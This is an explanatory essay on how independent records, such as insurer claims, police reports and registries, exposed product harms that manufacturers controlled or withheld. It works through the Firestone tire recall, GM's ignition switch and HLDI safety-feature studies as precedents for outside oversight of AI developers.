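# Independent data sources that exposed product harms, and their possible equivalents for AI

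## What it takes to find a product's harms without the manufacturer

The companies that make cars, drugs and medical devices usually learn about injuries from their products before anyone else. Customers complain to them, doctors write to them, dealers send them warranty claims, and some newer products transmit data to them. Governments have responded mainly by requiring companies to report what they learn. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports for drugs and medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects them for vehicles.

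A manufacturer has an *information monopoly* when it alone holds the records needed to tell whether its product causes harm. An *independent source* is a set of records that the manufacturer does not collect or select and cannot withhold. Insurers' files, hospital records and national registers have all served as independent sources, although they were mostly kept for other purposes. The problem of information monopoly now arises with general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots, because their developers hold most of the records of how people use them.

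### Why regulators depend on the companies they oversee

Companies test a drug before approval on fairly few patients for a fairly short time, so trials miss some harms. In *FDA's Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance System*, the FDA pharmacist Kim Swank writes that of 222 new medicines the agency approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later needed a new boxed warning, a safety announcement or withdrawal from the market. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. It relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which patients and health professionals submit voluntarily and which don't show how many people took the drug. Most of these people report to the manufacturer. By Swank's figures, about 95% of reports reach the FDA through companies and the rest come directly. A company must send a report quickly if the event is both serious and unexpected, but may send most others in periodic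 batches, so its own staff make the first judgement about which events meet those criteria.

NHTSA gives carmakers even more discretion over how they report harms. Under the TREAD Act of 2000, they send the agency quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage, along with details of every claim that involves a death or injury. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, examined this system in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Carmakers had to sort incidents into 24 categories, though a vehicle may contain more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA declined to advise them on how. The agency had never used its legal power to inspect their records. The head of its defects office told the auditors that he relied on the "honor system", and his staff said that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor"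 in reports to avoid the word "fire".

Drivers can complain to NHTSA directly, without going through the companies, and nearly 78,000 did so in 2014. One employee sorted the complaints, roughly 330 a day, alongside other duties, and set aside about 90% of them. The DOT Office of Inspector General was still finding fault eight years after its earlier audit, in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023).

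Companies fail to report harms for reasons that range from bad software to crime. Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims to NHTSA between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014), which Honda commissioned, traced much of the problem to one date field. Honda's software forwarded a claim only if someone had entered the date on which the company received it in writing, and the staff who opened the files did not know this. Often a file began with a phone call, the letter came later, and nobody went back to add the date, so the claim never left the legal department. Klein blamed poor communication among three departments. He was working for Honda, so one may discount that a little, but the mechanism is specific and believable. NHTSA staff noticed in late 2011 or early 2012 that a few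 incidents in a Honda spreadsheet were missing from the company's regular reports. They phoned to ask about it, but the agency took no enforcement action until Honda itself reported the gap in 2014.

Something similar may have happened at Tesla. In September 2025, NHTSA asked the company about crashes it had reported several months or more after they occurred (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The agency's order on driver-assistance systems generally requires a company to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA had also received allegations that Tesla never reported some crashes, and it had to ask Tesla whether this was true.

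Other companies knowingly kept quiet. General Motors (GM) admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly ignition-switch defect to NHTSA. *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015) put the delay at about 20 months, when the rules required disclosure within five days. GM staff had kept their inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, while dealers went on selling used cars with the switch. The medical-device maker Olympus pleaded guilty in 2018 to withholding required reports about infections connected to its duodenoscopes, which doctors pass down the throat to examine the gut. It took in about $40 million from US sales of the scopes during the period in question, according to *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Admit Distributing Endoscopes* (U.S. Department of Justice). Olympus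 also had a report from an outside expert at Delft University of Technology, who had found crevices in the scope's tip that could harbour bacteria, but it did not file a supplementary report about this. The expert's report was not an independent source, because Olympus could withhold it.

Nobody knows how common each of these explanations is. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports that device makers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. The law gave manufacturers 30 days to report. They sent 71% of the reports on time and 13.5% late, and two thirds of the late ones came more than six months after the company had learned of the event. The release's figure of more than 1.2 million missed deadlines includes about 685,000 reports with missing or invalid dates, which may or may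 not have been late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so late reporting may be a problem at a few firms more than across the industry. The researchers could not determine why any of the reports were late.

### Four facts, and one table

An outsider who wants to check a product for harms without the company's help has to find out who used it, which version they used, what happened to them, and what would have happened if they hadn't used it.

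*Exposure* means using a product or coming into contact with it, and *exposure ascertainment* means working out who used it, when, how much and in which version. Mistakes in this step can hide a real harm. Even regulators have trouble identifying versions. For example, several companies sell the biological medicine filgrastim, so a report that gives only that name does not identify the product the patient received. Since 2017 the FDA has recommended that the names of new biological medicines include a meaningless four-letter suffix to tell them apart.

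The *outcome* is the injury, illness or crash that the product may have caused. Outsiders can often see outcomes because hospitals, police forces and insurers record them for their own reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the product, so researchers estimate it from similar people who did not use it.

Suppose that two imaginary drugs, A and B, each have 40 heart attacks among their users in a year.

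| Group | People | Heart attacks in a year | Rate per 100,000 people | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of drug A | 400,000 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Users of drug B | 50,000 | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| Comparable non-users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | (comparison group) |

The *denominator* is the number of users or the amount of use, such as miles driven. Dividing the number of cases by it gives a *rate*. *Relative risk* is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users. For drug B, it is 80 divided by 10, or 8. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means users fare worse.

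Drug A's users had exactly as many heart attacks as expected without the drug. Drug B's users would have had about 5 without it, so about 35 of their 40 heart attacks are excess. The group with the most heart attacks took neither drug. Someone with only the column of cases could not tell A from B.

Real reports are harder to use than this, because they cover an unknown share of the cases. The FDA warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a harm occurs, and that publicity and time on the market affect how many people report. Brand recognition can affect this too. Companies that sell a brand-name drug generally go on submitting the vast majority of reports even after generic copies arrive, which Swank attributes to patients and doctors knowing the brand. Ranking manufacturers by number of reports would therefore mostly measure how well known their brands are.

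A handful of cases can be persuasive if the details are good. Swank describes how the FDA followed up a published report of a patient on ticagrelor, an anti-clotting drug. The patient had developed complete atrioventricular block, in which electrical signals stop passing from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. Reviewers searched for other patients who developed a block within a month of starting the drug, and kept only those who recovered after stopping it or stayed on it with a pacemaker. They found 27 cases, 15 of them within a day of the first dose, and the drug's label gained a warning. The reviewers had no denominator from which to calculate a rate. The evidence was mainly the timing, along with an earlier trial finding that the drug could slow the heart.

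### Confounding, and three ways to study a harm

Ticagrelor may not have caused the blocks in these cases, because doctors give it to people with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and a heart attack can itself cause a block. This problem is called *confounding*, a difference between users and non-users, other than the product, that affects the outcome. Confounding can produce a large relative risk even when the product has no effect. Suppose that doctors prescribe drug B mainly to people with heart disease, and that such people have 80 heart attacks per 100,000 a year whether they take it or not. Comparing users with non-users who also have heart disease then gives a relative risk of 1, and the 8 in the table comes entirely from choosing the wrong non-users.

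How well a study can deal with this depends on its design. A *case series*, such as the ticagrelor cases, describes several patients with the same exposure and a similar outcome, without a comparison group. A single attentive doctor can produce one quickly, but *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies in systematic reviews* points out that nobody can calculate a risk or a relative risk from it.

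In a *cohort study*, researchers record who is exposed and who is not, follow both groups over time, and compare what happens to them, as Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007) explain in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*. The table above has the form of a cohort study. This design gives rates directly, but it requires many people when the outcome is rare. At a rate of 10 heart attacks per 100,000 people a year, researchers who followed 10,000 users for a year would expect to see one.

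In a *case-control study*, researchers collect people who have had the outcome (cases) and a sample of people who have not (controls), and compare how many in each group used the product. In the drug B example, 140 people had heart attacks. Of these, 40 had taken the drug and 100 had not, so the odds of exposure were 40 to 100, or 0.4. A random sample of 2,100 people without heart attacks would contain about 100 users and 2,000 non-users, for odds of 0.05. Dividing 0.4 by 0.05 gives 8, the same answer as before, from 2,240 people instead of more than a million. Because researchers use the controls to estimate how common use of the product is, outsiders can do such a study without sales or usage figures, provided that the controls come from the same population as the cases.

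Cohort and case-control researchers can reduce confounding by choosing non-users with the same illness, or by adjusting for age, sex and other differences, though they can adjust only for what somebody recorded. Sometimes they can compare people with themselves instead. Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote a study of mobile phones and car crashes in which researchers compared each driver's phone use just before the crash with the same driver's use at equivalent times in the previous week. This avoids comparing reckless drivers, who may well use their phones more, with careful ones.

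### Signal, test and action

A *signal* is a pattern that suggests a product may be causing harm and needs a proper test. Someone has to notice the pattern to raise a signal. Testing it requires a comparison of the kind just described, or an engineering investigation that establishes the cause. Getting a recall or a warning requires legal authority, or enough pressure on those who have it.

Years can pass between these steps, as they did with GM's ignition switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys. The agency's contractors categorized the complaint partly as a headlight problem. By February 2014, NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles. That count includes every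 kind of fault, and it is hard to interpret without a denominator, such as the number of vehicles on the road.

NHTSA ran statistical checks on the carmakers' quarterly counts, but the DOT Office of Inspector General found that it had not consistently worked out what the results would look like if no vehicle had a defect, so it could not tell a trend from chance. In November 2007, its staff considered a proposal to investigate air bags that had failed to deploy in the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, but decided against it and did not record why. GM began its recall in February 2014. Its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015, but the company acknowledged 15 deaths when it settled with prosecutors that September.

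An independent source can help at any of these stages, and the stage determines what the source has to contain. Someone may use it to find a harm first, as the Wisconsin State Patrol nearly did in this case. In a February 2007 report on a fatal Cobalt crash, the State Patrol noted that the ignition had apparently been in the "accessory" position, which prevented the air bags from deploying, and that NHTSA's website had five complaints of Cobalt switches turning off on the road. GM sent the report to NHTSA that year, but the two employees who reviewed the file there missed the connection between the switch and the air bags. Prosecutors say that GM knew of the connection by the spring of 2012.

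Other sources confirm a harm that people already suspect. Confirmation usually requires a denominator and a comparison group. It can matter more than the original discovery because it shows how large the risk is. The same records may also clear the product.

Overturning a manufacturer's denial is the hardest part. The company can dispute any of the four facts, and it usually has the best records of who used the product and in which version. It can also concede the events and deny that they matter. In June 2005, GM publicly acknowledged that the switch existed and gave assurances that it was not a safety concern. Evidence that the air bags failed when the switch slipped could have settled that argument in a way that more complaints about stalled engines could not. Less than two years later, some of that evidence was already in the police report from Wisconsin.

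## State Farm's claims files and the Firestone tire recall

The TREAD Act, which requires carmakers to send NHTSA their claims figures, grew out of a case in which an insurer noticed a defect before the regulator did. During the 1990s, some Firestone ATX and Wilderness tires lost their tread at speed. In these failures, called *tread separations*, the outer of the two steel belts under the tread peeled away and took the tread with it. Many of the tires were on Ford Explorers, and some of these SUVs rolled over. State Farm, the largest car insurer in the United States, told NHTSA about a cluster of the failures in July 1998. The agency opened an investigation almost two years later, after a Houston television station had reported on the failures.

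### Boyden's e-mail and phone calls

State Farm insured about one in five American cars. When its claims handlers saw something unusual, they could phone headquarters to ask whether a recall or an investigation was under way. Samuel Boyden, a research administrator, worked in the office that took these calls and kept a record of them. He testified under oath about what happened at a hearing in September 2000 (House Committee on Commerce, 2001). In June 1998, a handler called about a tread separation on a Firestone ATX tire, and three more calls came in July. Boyden looked back through his records and found others, which brought the total to 21. Fourteen of the tires had been on 1991 to 1995 model-year Explorers, and two people had died. He saw no such pattern with any other tire at the time.

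On July 22, Boyden spoke to NHTSA and then e-mailed it the 21 cases. The agency already sent him a monthly list of its recalls and investigations, and he shared claims information on about 150 of them a year. Usually NHTSA asked first, but this time he volunteered the information, and he heard nothing back about the tires.

Accounts of his later contacts with NHTSA vary, and his testimony is the best guide. In mid-1999 he phoned the agency and mentioned ten more cases from the second half of 1998. On December 2, 1999, NHTSA called him about several vehicle issues, and he reported additional cases numbering in the "mid-30's", for a total of about 66. In April 2000 the agency asked for an update, and he sent a breakdown of 70 reports going back to 1996. The 70 probably include most of the earlier cases. State Farm had logged the December call but not the one in mid-1999, and NHTSA had no record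 of either.

Accounts also conflicted over whether State Farm had warned Firestone. Insurance Journal's *State Farm Responds to Report It Alerted Firestone to Tire Problems* (2000) described a news report that the insurer had done so as early as 1997, and a State Farm spokesman's denial later the same day. The testimony supports the denial. Boyden had no contact with Firestone, but individual claims handlers did, because an insurer that has paid a customer can try to recover the money from the company at fault (subrogation). State Farm's lawyer knew of at least six such claims against Firestone. Firestone therefore received individual claims from different offices, and there is no sign that anyone at State Farm showed it the pattern.

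NHTSA had trouble explaining what it had done with the e-mail. Its administrator, Sue Bailey, who had been in the job for three weeks, first told the committee that an employee had analyzed the cases in 1998 and that a memo existed. The memo was in fact from August 2000, when staff were trying to reconstruct events, and the employee did not remember receiving the e-mail. Congressional investigators found the e-mail in an agency file, but nobody had entered the 21 cases in the complaints database, which Bailey agreed should have been done.

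She maintained that they would not have justified an investigation anyway. This is hard to accept given NHTSA's own figures. The agency later told the committee that a search of its database for these tire models at the end of 1998 would have found 14 complaints, only one of which mentioned tread separation. State Farm's cases would have raised the totals to 35 complaints and 22 tread separations.

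### Television, complaints and the recall

On February 7, 2000, KHOU-TV in Houston broadcast a report on the tires. The report highlighted two deaths and alluded to others. NHTSA asked for details, but the station had not provided them by September. The publicity did prompt other people, including reporters and lawyers for crash victims, to contact the agency.

Some lawyers had known about the tire failures for years. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 59 lawsuits by the end of 1999. Neither the companies nor the victims' lawyers had told NHTSA about them, and no rule required them to. Clarence Ditlow, director of the Center for Auto Safety, testified that Ford and Firestone had been settling cases with gag orders.

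The complaints that NHTSA had received rose as follows, by Bailey's figures:

| Date | Total complaints | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 46 | 1 |
| May 2, 2000 | 90 | 4 |
| August 1, 2000 | 193 | 21 |
| August 9, 2000 | more than 300 | 46 |
| August 31, 2000 | 1,400 | 88 |

Many of the later complaints presumably described older crashes that people had not thought to report or had not connected with the tires, since the tires can't have become thirty times more dangerous in eight months.

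NHTSA opened its investigation on May 2 and suggested a recall to Firestone on August 4. Five days later the company announced a recall of 14.4 million tires, about 6.5 million of which were still on the road. At the end of August, NHTSA asked Firestone to add roughly 1.4 million more. The company declined, partly because some of the failure rates rested on a single claim, and the agency issued a public warning instead. Firestone had a point, because one failure can produce a high rate when few tires of a type exist. A member of the committee cited one tire with a rate of 85.5 on NHTSA's scale, far above the cut-off of 12.6, based on one claim.

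### What Firestone and Ford already had

Firestone had much better evidence than State Farm. In 1992, customers and crash victims made 16 claims against it for damage or injury involving these tires. According to a company chart that the House Committee on Commerce examined, there were 294 claims in 1997, 384 in 1998 and 772 in 1999. An internal memo from January 2000 attributed 57% of the previous year's separations to the plant in Decatur, Illinois, which made about 18% of the tires.

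The company's executives said they had never used claims to judge how a tire was performing. They relied on warranty returns, which looked normal. Warranty returns were a poor way to detect tread separations, because a tire can seem sound until it comes apart, so its owner has no reason to return it earlier. The committee's chairman said he had inspected the four recalled tires on his own Explorer that morning and that they looked perfectly normal. One of the executives conceded that Firestone should have treated the Decatur figures as a warning.

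Ford asked Firestone for its claims data on June 8, 2000, but Firestone wanted a confidentiality agreement first and did not provide the data until July 28. By the first week of August, Ford's analysis had shown that the tires Firestone was about to recall accounted for a disproportionate number of claims, as did tires from Decatur. Ford had also received about 1,100 complaints from owners about blowouts, tread separations and other failures of these tires, according to a July 2000 company document that Ditlow cited.

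Both companies also knew of failures abroad. In 1998 a Ford dealer in Saudi Arabia wrote that his concerns went back to mid-1997, and asked whether it would take a death before anyone acted. According to a Ford memo from March 1999, Firestone's lawyers had reservations about notifying Saudi customers, partly because they thought the companies would then have to tell the US Department of Transportation, since Firestone sold the same product in the United States. Firestone's executives testified that they knew of a question about this but knew of no such position. Ford began replacing the tires in the Gulf states in September 1999 and in Venezuela the following May, and also replaced them in four other countries. US rules did not require it to tell NHTSA about these replacements. Firestone blamed heat, high speeds and underinflation for the Saudi failures, and insisted that the 16-inch tire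 involved there performed very well in the United States.

### Why an insurer could see the pattern

Few drivers think to contact a federal agency when a tire fails. About 500 of the roughly 50,000 complaints NHTSA received each year concerned tires. Insurers hear about crashes because customers want to be paid, and they have a financial reason to find out who made the failed tire. State Farm also collected reports from across the country in one office, so Boyden could connect cases that individual claims handlers might have blamed on bad luck.

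The government's database of fatal crashes, which it compiles from police reports, could not have served the same purpose. Members of the committee said that by the end of 1998 it contained 29 deaths in Explorers with these Firestone tires, and asked why NHTSA had missed them. The agency replied that the database did not record the brand of tire, so nobody could have searched for it. State Farm's reports recorded both the harm and the brand of tire.

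Handlers decided for themselves whether to phone headquarters, so Boyden's cases were far from complete, and he stressed that they were not all of State Farm's claims. He also removed names and vehicle numbers to protect customers' privacy, so NHTSA would have had to go back to him before it could interview anyone.

The larger weakness was that he sent the number of failures without the total number of tires. Bailey compared the 21 cases with more than 40 million tires, which gives about one failure for every two million. Tires also fail from punctures, wear and underinflation, so some failures are normal. She argued that a handful of failed tires does not justify an investigation, although one defective seat belt may. An official who didn't know how many separations to expect from a comparable tire could reasonably have thought that 21 was not unusual.

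But Bailey's calculation understated the strength of State Farm's evidence. The company insured only a fifth of the country's cars and had recorded only some of its own cases, so the right denominator was much smaller. Many of the tires were also too new to have failed, because separations usually take several years to develop. And she averaged NHTSA's 46 complaints over nine years, to get about five a year, which would hide a recent increase. Boyden's reports rose from 14 in 1998 to about 35 in 1999. Handlers may have become more alert to the problem, but the rise was steep enough to justify a phone call. State Farm could probably have made its case harder to dismiss by reporting the number of failures per insured Explorer. It knew how many Explorers it insured, and insurers routinely calculate losses per insured vehicle.

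The law did not require a high failure rate either. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court ruled that a part could be defective if more than a trivial number failed, even if the failures were not a substantial percentage of the parts produced. Ditlow pointed out that NHTSA had opened the wheel investigation after a single complaint. In his experience, the agency usually acted when it had several complaints and more than one death, and he was shocked that it had not acted on the Firestone tires.

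### What was wrong with the tires

After the recall, NHTSA spent more than a year examining similar Wilderness tires that Firestone had not recalled, most of them from its plants in Wilson, North Carolina, and Joliette, Quebec. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) traced the failures to cracks at the edge of the upper steel belt, where rubber sticks poorly to the bare, cut ends of the steel cords. The cracks can spread between the two belts until the tread flies off. Tire makers guard against this with a strip of rubber called a belt wedge. Firestone's wedge was generally thinner than its competitors' and often thinner than the company's own target. Firestone thickened the wedge and changed its material in March and April 1998, a few months before Boyden's e-mail.

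Investigators collected tires at random from southern states, where most of the failures had occurred, and used an imaging method called shearography to look for hidden separations. The cracks were far more severe in the Firestone tires than in other makes. Failure records also showed that tires from the Wilson and Joliette plants were failing in much the same way as the recalled ATX tires had at the same age, and that they did far worse than the Goodyear tires Ford had fitted to many Explorers. In October 2001, NHTSA made an initial decision that two sizes of Wilderness AT tires made before May 1998 were defective when used on SUVs. One was the 16-inch size that Firestone had defended after the Saudi failures. Firestone recalled more tires that month.

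The report also gives some idea of how much Firestone's files left out. As of March 2001, Firestone's claims on the recalled tires and those still under investigation involved 74 deaths. By September, NHTSA had used complaints from all sources to link 192 deaths to the same tires. The six months between the counts may explain part of the difference. The tires were probably involved in more than 192 deaths, because many complaints did not identify the tire. The identification code was on the inner sidewall, where few owners would look.

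None of this explained why Decatur had done so badly. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Princeton economists Krueger and Mas (2002) investigated whether a labor dispute was responsible. In early 1994, Firestone had demanded lower pay for new workers and 12-hour rotating shifts. Workers at Decatur went on strike that July, the company hired replacements, and the two sides did not settle until December 1996. Wilson had no strike, and Joliette had a shorter one without replacement workers.

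At the hearing, a congressman had noted that tires Decatur made while replacement workers were there had 404 claims per million, against 183 per million for those it made afterwards. But the later tires were less than four years old, and many had not had time to fail. Krueger and Mas allowed for this by comparing failures by plant, year of production and age of the tire. They used compensation claims against Firestone and, separately, complaints to NHTSA. In both sets of records, Decatur's tires from the years of the dispute failed significantly more often than its other tires or those from other plants. They also did worse in Firestone's laboratory tests, which kept speed, load and pressure constant, so it is harder to blame the drivers or the Explorer for the difference.

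Poorly trained replacement workers do not seem to be the whole explanation. Monthly figures showed the most excess claims for tires made in early 1994, before the strike, and in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. Krueger and Mas concluded that the labor dispute was a major contributing factor. Their conclusion is compatible with NHTSA's findings if the design left little margin for error at every plant and the work at Decatur was worse. Krueger and Mas warned against generalizing from one company, especially one they could study only because its tires had failed.

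The economists' warranty figures also cast doubt on Firestone's claim that its usual measures had shown nothing wrong. By 2000, tread separations had led customers to return one in 400 of the tires that the Decatur plant made in 1995. Firestone had held such records all along, but the economists could use them only because the recall, the hearings and the lawsuits had made them public.

### Early-warning reports and who may read them

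Bailey told the House Committee on Commerce that NHTSA would have acted sooner if it had known about the claims against Firestone or the replacements abroad. She conceded that the agency could have asked for both. Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn, which required manufacturers to report such claims and replacements without being asked. The Act did not place a similar duty on insurers, although Bailey had promised to set up a formal way for NHTSA to receive their information.

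Tire makers began sending early-warning reports in December 2003. The reports cover production as well as warranty returns and claims, so NHTSA can calculate rates. According to the Department of Transportation, the data contributed to a recall of some Firestone Steeltex tires in 2004. NHTSA had 1,451 complaints about the Steeltex tires outside that recall, 908 of which mentioned tread separation, but the early-warning data showed that their rates of property-damage claims were generally close to or below the average for light-truck tires. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows* describes another recall, allegedly prompted by early-warning data, of 250,000 Bridgestone tires from a plant in Japan. The company estimated that only 27,000 of them were still in use.

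Outsiders cannot check most of this work, a problem Ditlow had raised at the hearing. During a campaign over the Firestone 500 tire in the 1970s, his group could phone people who had complained to NHTSA and ask for the code on the tire. By 2000 the agency was withholding complainants' names from the public, though it gave them to manufacturers if the complainants agreed. Ditlow wanted any new data to go to an independent body, or at least to be open to groups like his.

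NHTSA chose to keep much of the data that manufacturers submit under the TREAD Act confidential because it judged that publication would harm them competitively. It publishes figures on claims for deaths, injuries and property damage, but not the companies' warranty data or the complaints they receive from customers. Public Citizen sued over the policy. The tire makers' trade association argued that the TREAD Act prohibited disclosure, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2008. NHTSA's rule still kept tire production figures secret, so an outsider could count the claims against a tire but not calculate its failure rate.

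## Insurance loss data as a check on carmakers' safety claims

State Farm's warning to NHTSA included a count of failed Firestone tires but not the number in use. By then, American insurers had been pooling their claims for a quarter of a century, with a denominator for calculating claim rates. The pooled records would not have identified a bad tire, though, because they don't show what kind of crash led to a claim. Researchers have used them mostly to test whether cars with a new safety feature have fewer claims than cars without it.

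### Who keeps the records and who pays

Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 to support other people's safety work, and it became a research organization a decade later (IIHS, *Who we are*). Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), has collected and analyzed insurance claims since 1972. More than 100 insurers fund the two nonprofits in proportion to their premiums, and those that together hold about 85% of the US market for private car liability insurance supply the claims data (IIHS, *Membership*).

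Insurers have an interest in the results because they pay for crashes, so they gain from any effective safety equipment that somebody else buys. The researchers they fund are therefore probably inclined to favor safety equipment, which makes unfavorable findings from IIHS and HLDI easier to believe. Insurers also lose money if they give a discount for a feature that doesn't reduce claims. They have less at stake in how particular models rank. Many use HLDI's figures to adjust collision premiums, but NHTSA tells car buyers that the adjustment is usually small.

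### From claims to a relative frequency

HLDI can work out a car's make, model and year from its vehicle identification number (VIN). Insurers also report how long they covered each car, and HLDI adds this up in *insured vehicle years*. One car insured for a year counts as one, and so do two cars insured for six months each. *Claim frequency* is the number of claims divided by insured vehicle years, and *claim severity* is the average payment per claim. Multiplying them gives the *overall loss*, or the average cost of claims per car per year. HLDI then scales each figure so that the average for all vehicles is 100, as its analyst Di Huang explains in *Auto insurance*.

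HLDI does this separately for six types of insurance. *Collision* coverage pays for crash damage to the insured driver's own car, and *property damage liability* pays for damage the driver does to other people's property. For 2022–24 models, the average collision loss was $604 per insured vehicle year. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Insured vehicle years | Claims | Claims per 100 vehicle years | Average payment | Loss per vehicle year |
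|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $500 |
| All vehicles | 50 million | 4 million | 8 | $7,550 | $604 |

The model's relative claim frequency is 10 divided by 8, or 125 on HLDI's scale. Its relative overall loss is 83, because it is cheap to repair. An insurer might be happy with this car even though its owners have 25% more claims than average. Claim frequency is usually a better guide to safety than overall loss.

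A score of 125 doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the car, because the car may attract bad drivers. Huang suggests this is true of the Dodge Challenger, which has high losses under every type of coverage. Insured vehicle years also measure time rather than miles, so a car that is often parked tends to have fewer claims. This is partly why luxury and sports cars have relatively few collision claims, since their owners often have more cars than drivers.

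HLDI allows for such differences with regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019), the other factors included the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, the density of vehicles in the area, and the deductible (the part of the bill the driver pays). The model has a coefficient for each feature's effect on the logarithm of claim frequency. For automatic emergency braking on the Nissan Rogue, the coefficient for collision claims was −0.0201. Since e^−0.0201 is about 0.98, cars with the feature had about 2% fewer claims than otherwise similar cars. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.7% fewer to 1.8% more, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. Property damage liability claims were about 9% lower, a statistically significant difference.

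### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can keep steering during hard braking. They performed well on test tracks, and carmakers advertised them heavily. Seven General Motors models provided a good test because they did not offer antilock brakes in the 1991 model year and had them as standard equipment in 1992. In January 1994, HLDI reported that the brakes had made no difference to the frequency or severity of claims.

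IIHS accused carmakers of misleading advertising, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study*. The carmakers complained that the sample was very small, and a GM spokesman called the data "cursory". According to WardsAuto, a GM vice president said that anti-lock brakes worked exceedingly well but that many drivers didn't understand how to get the most out of them. He may have been right, but this is a weak defense of the advertising, since ordinary drivers bought the cars.

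The government's evidence supported HLDI and suggested an explanation. An early NHTSA analysis found that cars with antilock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Leonard Evans, who worked for GM, studied the same seven models in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), using police reports from five states. He estimated that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind, presumably because they stopped sooner. The risk of rolling over, relative to other crashes, was 39% higher (±16 percentage points). HLDI could not have found any of this because its claims data don't record the type of crash.

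The brakes may still have had a small benefit. Evans cites a Canadian insurance study that found 9% fewer claims, though the average claim cost 10% more. Evans also cites a study of police reports that found 6% to 8% fewer crashes. But a later NHTSA study found that the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero.

HLDI has found large benefits in other cases using the same method. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, reduced overall collision losses by 15% to 17%, and the federal government now requires it on new passenger vehicles. Motorcycles with antilock brakes had over 20% fewer collision claims in earlier HLDI studies, but those findings have had less effect on policy. IIHS petitioned NHTSA twice in ten years to require antilock brakes on motorcycles, as more than 30 countries do. IIHS president David Harkey testified in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's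 *Looking Under the Hood* (2025) that the institute had received no response. IIHS has no regulatory powers, so it relies on persuading NHTSA, carmakers and car buyers.

### Partial driving automation

Partial automation systems steer the car and control its speed, mainly on highways, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Some buyers regard them as safety features. HLDI's first results for Nissan's system, ProPILOT Assist, encouraged this view. In the 2019 study, the system was associated with 12% fewer property damage liability claims and 28% to 43% fewer injury claims, depending on the coverage. HLDI wrote that early evidence indicated the system was preventing crashes, but warned that it might be premature to credit the steering function.

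The warning was justified. Only one of those reductions was statistically significant, and cars with ProPILOT Assist accounted for just 2% (about 9,000) of the study's 462,235 insured vehicle years. When HLDI studied the Rogue again in 2021, it found no benefit beyond that of forward collision warning and automatic braking, according to IIHS (2024).

HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) drew on 8 million insured vehicle years. BMWs with a package of automatic braking, adaptive cruise control and steering assistance had 25.0% fewer property damage liability claims than cars with none of these features. The reduction was 24.7% for a similar package without steering assistance.

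These studies could have missed a real benefit, because people use the systems mainly on fast roads and most claims come from minor, low-speed crashes. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states, which identified the type of crash and road. At first sight, the results favored ProPILOT Assist. Rogues that had it were in 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only warning and automatic braking were in 49% fewer.

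But Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners must have been at least partly responsible. Better headlights may have contributed, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on either kind of road. Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". The newest cars in these studies date from 2019, so later systems may do better.

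### What HLDI still needs from carmakers

A VIN generally doesn't show whether a car has an optional feature, so HLDI had to ask Nissan and BMW which cars had one. IIHS did the same with GM for a study of automatic braking, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (2018). BMW listed only the cars that had at least one of the features, and HLDI assumed the rest had none. If the list was incomplete, some cars with the features ended up in the comparison group, which would make the features look less effective than they were.

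A carmaker could also refuse to list the vehicles fitted with a safety feature. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) would still have independent records of insured vehicles and their claims, but it could not tell which vehicles had the feature. The antilock-brake study avoided this problem because the brakes became standard in a particular model year, which the vehicle identification number (VIN) shows.

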